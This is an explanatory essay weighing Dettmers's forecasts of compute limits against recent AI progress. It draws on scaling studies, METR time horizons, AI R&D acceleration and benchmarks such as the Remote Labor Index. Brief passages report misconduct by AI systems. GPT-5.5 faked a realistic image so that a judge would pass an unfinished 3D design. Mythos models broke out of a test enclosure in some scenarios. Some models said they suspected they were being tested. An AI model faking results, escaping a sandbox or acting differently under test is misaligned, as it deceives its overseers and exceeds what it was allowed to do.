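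If most gains work like this, they will fade when compute stops growing. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't measure the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. Writing in February 2026, he pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

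One generation of models can improve on the last with a smaller training run. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it chose a smaller model and put more effort into training after the initial pass over text. Progress still depends on computing, though, because companies also use chips to find out which methods work. Whitfill and colleagues, following another Epoch AI estimate, put training at only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing.

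### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the recent progress comes from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let them produce more tokens per question. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that both methods take a lot of computing power to improve models, and that one of them can produce little further improvement.

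Ord starts from two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later models fit the pattern. Ord estimates that o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

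Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to the total computing used for training because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1 percent as much computing as the initial training, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the initial amount. Once the two use equal amounts, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before gains from small increases in total computing ended. Developers could then still let models reason for longer, but every answer would take more computing.

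Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how long inference costs stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. The price of a given level of ability seems to fall five- to tenfold a year, so work that costs $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later. In a newer estimate, from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year.

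Ord's figure of 10,000 is also uncertain. He estimated it from a few points on graphs that lacked absolute numbers, and better training methods can change the slope. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one, though at much smaller scale.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly discussing different things. The falling price of existing abilities lets more people use them, and it matters a great deal to whether a machine costs less than a worker. But it doesn't show that developers can keep reaching new abilities at an affordable cost, which is what Ord's argument is about. Better reinforcement learning methods are a more direct answer to that argument.

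### Steady gains on growing compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It gained 16 points in the first 21 months and 24 in the next 21. Within each period the gains were fairly steady, although the compute used in the largest runs grew severalfold a year.

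Each year, developers multiplied their compute and the index rose by a similar number of points, as Dettmers's rule predicts. Under the rule, the gains would have shrunk if compute had grown by a fixed amount each year instead of by a fixed factor.

But the index can't separate the effect of compute from that of methods, data and research budgets, which grew during the same years. The index rose faster after 2024, while compute for the largest runs didn't start growing faster at that time, which suggests that this compute isn't the only driver. The index is also a statistical construction whose points have no fixed economic value, and steady gains on it have accompanied exponential growth in time horizons. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't mean that models are gaining the ability to do useful work at a constant rate. The index also shows no sign of a ceiling below the human level.

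### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of what would happen if developers could no longer increase compute so quickly. The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Methods improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

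The first factor allows new ideas to get harder to find as methods improve. The second contains the crucial assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the discovery of better methods. After a while, A then grows λ/β times as fast as E, in percentage terms. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

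where γ is the exponent of about 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen models. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because it slows the training runs and the improvement of methods equally.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, as *The Information* reported them in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. The time horizon would then reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, it would reach one month seven years later than the earlier trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the years of slower growth. If larger models also gain less from each increase in compute, as the flattening in the data might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks would grow from two years to seven.

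The calculation assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the rate of 2018 to 2025, which Dettmers denies. The same model can be applied to his scenario, in which chips stop improving. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the horizon should double about as often as compute does. If budgets doubled every year, the horizon would double once a year instead of every seven months. If budgets then grew only 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, each doubling would take 23 years. That would be close to the stall Dettmers predicts, but it would begin only when companies could no longer raise budgets faster than the economy grows, which would be in the early 2030s based on the earlier cost figures.

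The conclusions here depend on the link between algorithmic progress and compute. In the model, methods eventually stop improving if compute stops growing. If methods instead kept improving threefold a year without growth in compute, effective compute would grow threefold a year rather than 12.6-fold, and progress would continue at about 43 percent of its former pace. With Ho's figure of tenfold a year, progress would continue at about 62 percent of its former pace.

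The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress depends on more computing. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers reviewed past discoveries and found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. GPT-5 and recent gains from better data suggest that progress can continue without larger training runs, though perhaps not without growth in total research computing. In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss.

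### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, and few work out what happens when chips, money or electricity run short. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast when developers could afford enough compute to train such a system, using estimates of the brain's computing power as a guide. Her original median was about 2050. Epoch AI's newsletter on algorithmic progress reports a criticism that this date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated how fast algorithms improve, and it puts her latest estimate in the 2030s. Under her approach, changing that one uncertain rate of improvement can move the date a long way.

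Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* focuses on economic limits. It forecasts that the growth rate of AI revenue will fall by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles, just as revenue growth slowed in earlier booms. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take 25 years, and all ten would take 80. Revenue pays for chips, so this is a forecast about inputs to AI development. Its weak point is that AI able to do most remote work might earn money much faster than past technologies did.

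The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast a narrower event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the project's forecasting methods extended METR's time-horizon trend, which accounts for input limits only if they have already begun to slow the trend. Benjamin Todd's simpler extrapolation from Anthropic's internal 2026 data, which also assumes that no inputs run short, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of that research automated by the end of the year.

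The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 summarises a panel's judgements rather than the output of a model. The panel's members may have thought about power stations and budgets, but the median doesn't show how much weight they gave either. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a superhuman coder could arrive decades earlier without contradicting the forecast.

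### AI systems as AI researchers

If AI systems do more to improve AI, better methods could make up for slower growth in compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether this is happening. METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

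The estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he adds that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

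Employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Surveys like this are weak evidence, as METR (2026) had argued in May when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. Even if the estimate is accurate, making employees 12 times as productive while only doubling the pace of research would suggest that something else, perhaps computing for experiments, holds the research back.

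*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous source, offered a rival explanation in November 2026, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused Anthropic's speed-up, one might expect the whole industry to have accelerated twice, but each company accelerated once. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of the following autumn, and there are too few public scores to tell which explanation is right.

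In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated benchmark trends predict. Real work has unclear goals and no automatic test of success, so this is a serious warning about METR's "well-specified tasks". But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so they could both be right. There are signs that AI is helping at OpenAI too. Epoch AI reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 to 8 percent in a year.

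All of this evidence comes from periods when compute was growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, but that compute could still become one later. METR did not foresee a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident in that assessment. Coordination may be another limit. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide up their work and recombine the results.

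A variant of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes research labour gives a rough estimate of how much AI systems doing research would have to contribute. If compute is frozen, their figures for OpenAI imply that the time horizon grows only about 0.29 times as fast as research labour. To keep the horizon doubling every seven months, research labour, adjusted for quality, would have to grow about 60-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. AI research labour could grow much faster than that, but on a fixed stock of chips it could do so only if the AI systems became more efficient or more capable. If it grew 13-fold a year, as fast as Epoch AI says the price of AI is falling, the horizon would double every 11 months. That is probably too optimistic if compute is frozen, because falling prices also reflect cheaper chips.

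## How classical systems compare with people now

All current AI systems run on classical chips, so any task they do better than people doesn't require a quantum computer. Such comparisons are often hard to make because many tests have no human score and the companies that build the models run many of the tests themselves.

### Mathematics and physics

Open problems are a demanding test, because every specialist who has tried one has failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) mentioned that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. A cube is an easy case, since its six faces are loops and each edge borders two faces.

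Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Formalising a proof means restating it in steps so small that a program can check each one. The proof already existed, so the task required sustained accuracy more than discovery.

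Anthropic also credits the model with solving two open problems about black holes, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. Both rely on the idea that a quantum theory without gravity can describe certain universes that have gravity. In 1983, physicists showed that black holes form abruptly as a large universe of this kind heats up. A calculation for very small ones, begun in 2003, was too laborious to finish. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 finished it largely on its own and found that the change is abrupt in these universes too. The other result gives the exact limit of a technique that physicists had used for more than 15 years to rule out theories of quantum gravity in a simplified universe.

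All these claims come from the developers, who choose which successes to announce and don't list the problems their models failed to solve. The claims are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would solve an open problem, but a single confirmed solution is enough to show that a classical computer can solve one.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the test, first gave the games to about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, which excludes those who gave up.

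According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness treats every developer's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. With that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

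The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. The other score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it now finds that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

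The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Astra's Standard run cost about $26,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought about 2,000 human attempts.

### Long programming tasks

The best-known measure of how models compare with programmers is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. To find the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it fits a curve of roughly this form:

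P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of succeeding at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon can make a model seem more capable than it is, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. If h is 20 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 5 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 12 minutes. A model with a horizon of several working days could therefore still be too unreliable to do a 15-minute task unsupervised.

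Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a person. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside this range difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

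The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the successful human attempts and ignores the failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that counting human failures raises them by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of how long a task a given model can do.

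The measure also becomes less reliable when a model completes nearly all the tasks in the set, because its horizon then lies beyond the longest ones and a few failures more or less can change the estimate enormously. METR therefore has to keep finding longer tasks and people to time on them. In January 2026, it introduced a new set and re-estimated 14 of its 33 earlier horizons (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's evaluations again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

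### Research and judgement

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on the work of its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often they complete a task without help:

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

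If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two groups of tasks, METR's formula can convert these figures into rough time horizons. The 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 percent figures could easily be wrong, because they are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the table. But they show how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam, who looks at the 80 percent horizon, finds that its agents are falling behind the forecasts. The agents succeed much more often on long tasks than before, but they still fail too often on short ones.

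Anthropic's figures seem very different. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes METR's review of Mythos 5.2, which repeats the company's statement that the model solves a clear majority of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The models and companies differ, but the kind of task probably explains more of the gap. A benchmark task has a definite end and a test for success, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as success.

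METR's November update included tasks that require this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 describes a similar weakness. Teams of experts worked on research scenarios with the model's help, and most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But the report found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that had little to do with the problem and overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from earlier work. It was therefore more useful as an aid to experts who could recognise these failures than it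 would have been as a replacement for them.

### Office and freelance work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on it and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores of this kind can be much higher than the share of tasks a model finishes, which is what matters to a client who needs a completed tax return. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, at 45.9 percent, while its average score was 77.4 percent.

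*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Epoch AI is one small organisation that does mostly research, so the result is weak evidence about work in general.

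The broadest comparison with paid workers is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 29 hours and $633. Three experts compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

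| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch report on the index. The next best systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached only about 21 percent. The record has doubled roughly every three months, but it can't double twice more because the maximum score is 100 percent.

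Better models are probably the main cause of the increase, but the testers also improved the conditions. They raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. They also gave the models professional design software and added a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work and sends it back for revision. At $150 per attempt and a 41.3 percent success rate, each acceptable project would cost about $360. That is less than the average freelancer's price but more than the median, and it excludes the cost of identifying failed projects.

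In the July results, models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, so a time horizon measured on software can't predict how a model will do at freelance work in general.

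### Robots

Fable 5.2 can also control robots. Anthropic has shown it solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture, according to statements thezvi reproduces in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The company says the model controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was not specifically trained for.

On RoboDojo, a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 did better than other leading models and most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic reports no human score. A child can unscrew a bottle cap, so these demonstrations show progress from a low level. If a model trained mostly on other material can control a robot about as well as a specialised system, robots may need less data of their own than Dettmers assumes when he argues that such data cost too much to collect. But success in a simulation may not carry over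 to real objects.

### Do tests overstate or understate ability?

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do, because tests that a computer can mark tend to leave out messy work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly objects that many people treat a measure of software engineering as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers in general.

Automatic marking can also inflate results. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as the human experts did. One project asked for a 3D bathroom design and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Such a judge may overrate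 models more as they get better at producing convincing work.

Models may also behave differently in tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

There are also good reasons to think tests understate ability. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the model itself, by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score can therefore result from a poor test setup rather than a lack of ability.

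Public results also lag behind the best systems because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI companies have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. The comparison can also overstate human performance. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were all good enough to serve as a standard, so people score 100 percent by construction, but a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first.

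Both criticisms can be right, because they apply to different claims. A failed test is weak evidence that classical computers can't do something, since poor settings keep a model from performing at its best. Models also fail more often in ordinary use than on tidy tasks, so passing a test is weak evidence that a model can replace a worker. The human-judged freelance projects and the trials inside companies deserve the most weight on the question of replacement.

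### Three standards, three answers

On the most lenient reading, a system only has to do better than people on average at work on a screen, and whether any system does so depends on which people are counted. Fable 5.2 matched the hired professional on 41 percent of the freelance projects, so it still does worse than specialists on most of them. But few people could both design a ring in 3D and produce an animated advertisement. The best models probably already do better than a randomly chosen adult at most such work, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the 2020 concession, Dettmers asked only that models solve problems better than humans "on average", without specifying which humans.

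Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI who used Fable 5.2 before its release, reaches a similar view. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and says the model "almost" meets that definition. The definition excludes work with other people and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. When Mollick asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

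No current system meets the stricter standard, which also rules out mistakes that a competent person would avoid. In an early analysis of failed freelance projects, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had technical faults such as empty or corrupt files. Others showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some avoidable mistakes are becoming rarer. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by breaking out of a deliberately weak enclosure. The model used passwords or files outside the enclosure in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

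Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors or invented facts. This fits the failures of judgement that Anthropic and METR found. If he is right, "silly" is becoming the wrong word for what separates models from people, since competent researchers also make mistakes such as overrating a slightly new idea.

Classical systems are far behind people when the comparison includes physical work. The robot demonstrations involve single, simple actions, and the Remote Labor Index excludes physical work.

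### Dettmers's predictions so far

By the end of November 2026, some of Dettmers's predictions had come due and others had not.

| Prediction | When due | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reach their physical limits "within a couple of years" (2020) | About 2022 or 2023 | Wrong for overall performance, partly right for miniaturisation |
| After that, models "will not improve much further" (2020) | From about 2023 | Wrong |
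| The field switches to wafer-scale chips "in the next years" (2020) | Roughly the mid-2020s | Leading AI products still run mostly on GPUs and similar chips |
| One or two more years of scaling (2025) | December 2026 to December 2027 | Not yet due |
| Quantum computers overtake classical ones (2020) | 2035 to 2037 | Not yet due |

The 2020 prediction about chips was only partly right. Transistors are shrinking very slowly, as it said, but manufacturers found other ways to improve their chips, which now give more than three times the performance per dollar of those from 2020. Dettmers himself expected one such improvement. In the same comment, he said wafer-scale chips, which use a whole silicon disc as one processor, would bring "a huge boost". He could say that he meant only the basic limits of atoms, heat and light, and not everything engineers can do within them. But then reaching those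 limits doesn't stop progress, and his conclusion needs another reason.

His prediction about the models is harder to defend. He didn't specify a unit for his ceiling of two orders of magnitude, so nobody can say exactly when models passed it, but the change since 2020 is large in any reasonable unit. He also said quantum computers might provide excellent language processing even if they never led to AGI, but classical computers now provide it.

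In the 2020 comment, Dettmers wrote that hardware would remain "very, very far short" of human processing. This part of the comment can't be judged right or wrong, because the answer depends on the disputed estimate of the brain's computing power.

Dettmers's December 2025 forecast of a limit to scaling has held up poorly in its first year, if "scaling" means progress from all the methods developers use. Since then, the top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks has doubled in seven months, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. An approaching limit might have caused a slowdown by now, but Dettmers allowed up to two years, and progress may not slow until just before it reaches a limit.

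If "scaling" means only larger training runs, the evidence is weaker. Companies no longer disclose enough to show whether their largest runs have kept growing, and much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning. Dettmers could therefore be right that training runs stopped growing in 2026 or 2027, even if models kept improving by other means. That would confirm his hardware forecast but count against his argument, based on that forecast, that AGI will not happen.

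Two data centres with about three times the computing power of the current largest one should open around the turn of 2028, at the end of his two years, and will provide a better test of his forecast. If developers train much larger models there and the models are no better, he will have been roughly right about scaling. If the models are clearly better, his forecast will have been wrong even in its narrow sense. A construction delay would not settle the question, because a site can open late for lack of an electrical transformer or a permit, which would not show a physical limit.
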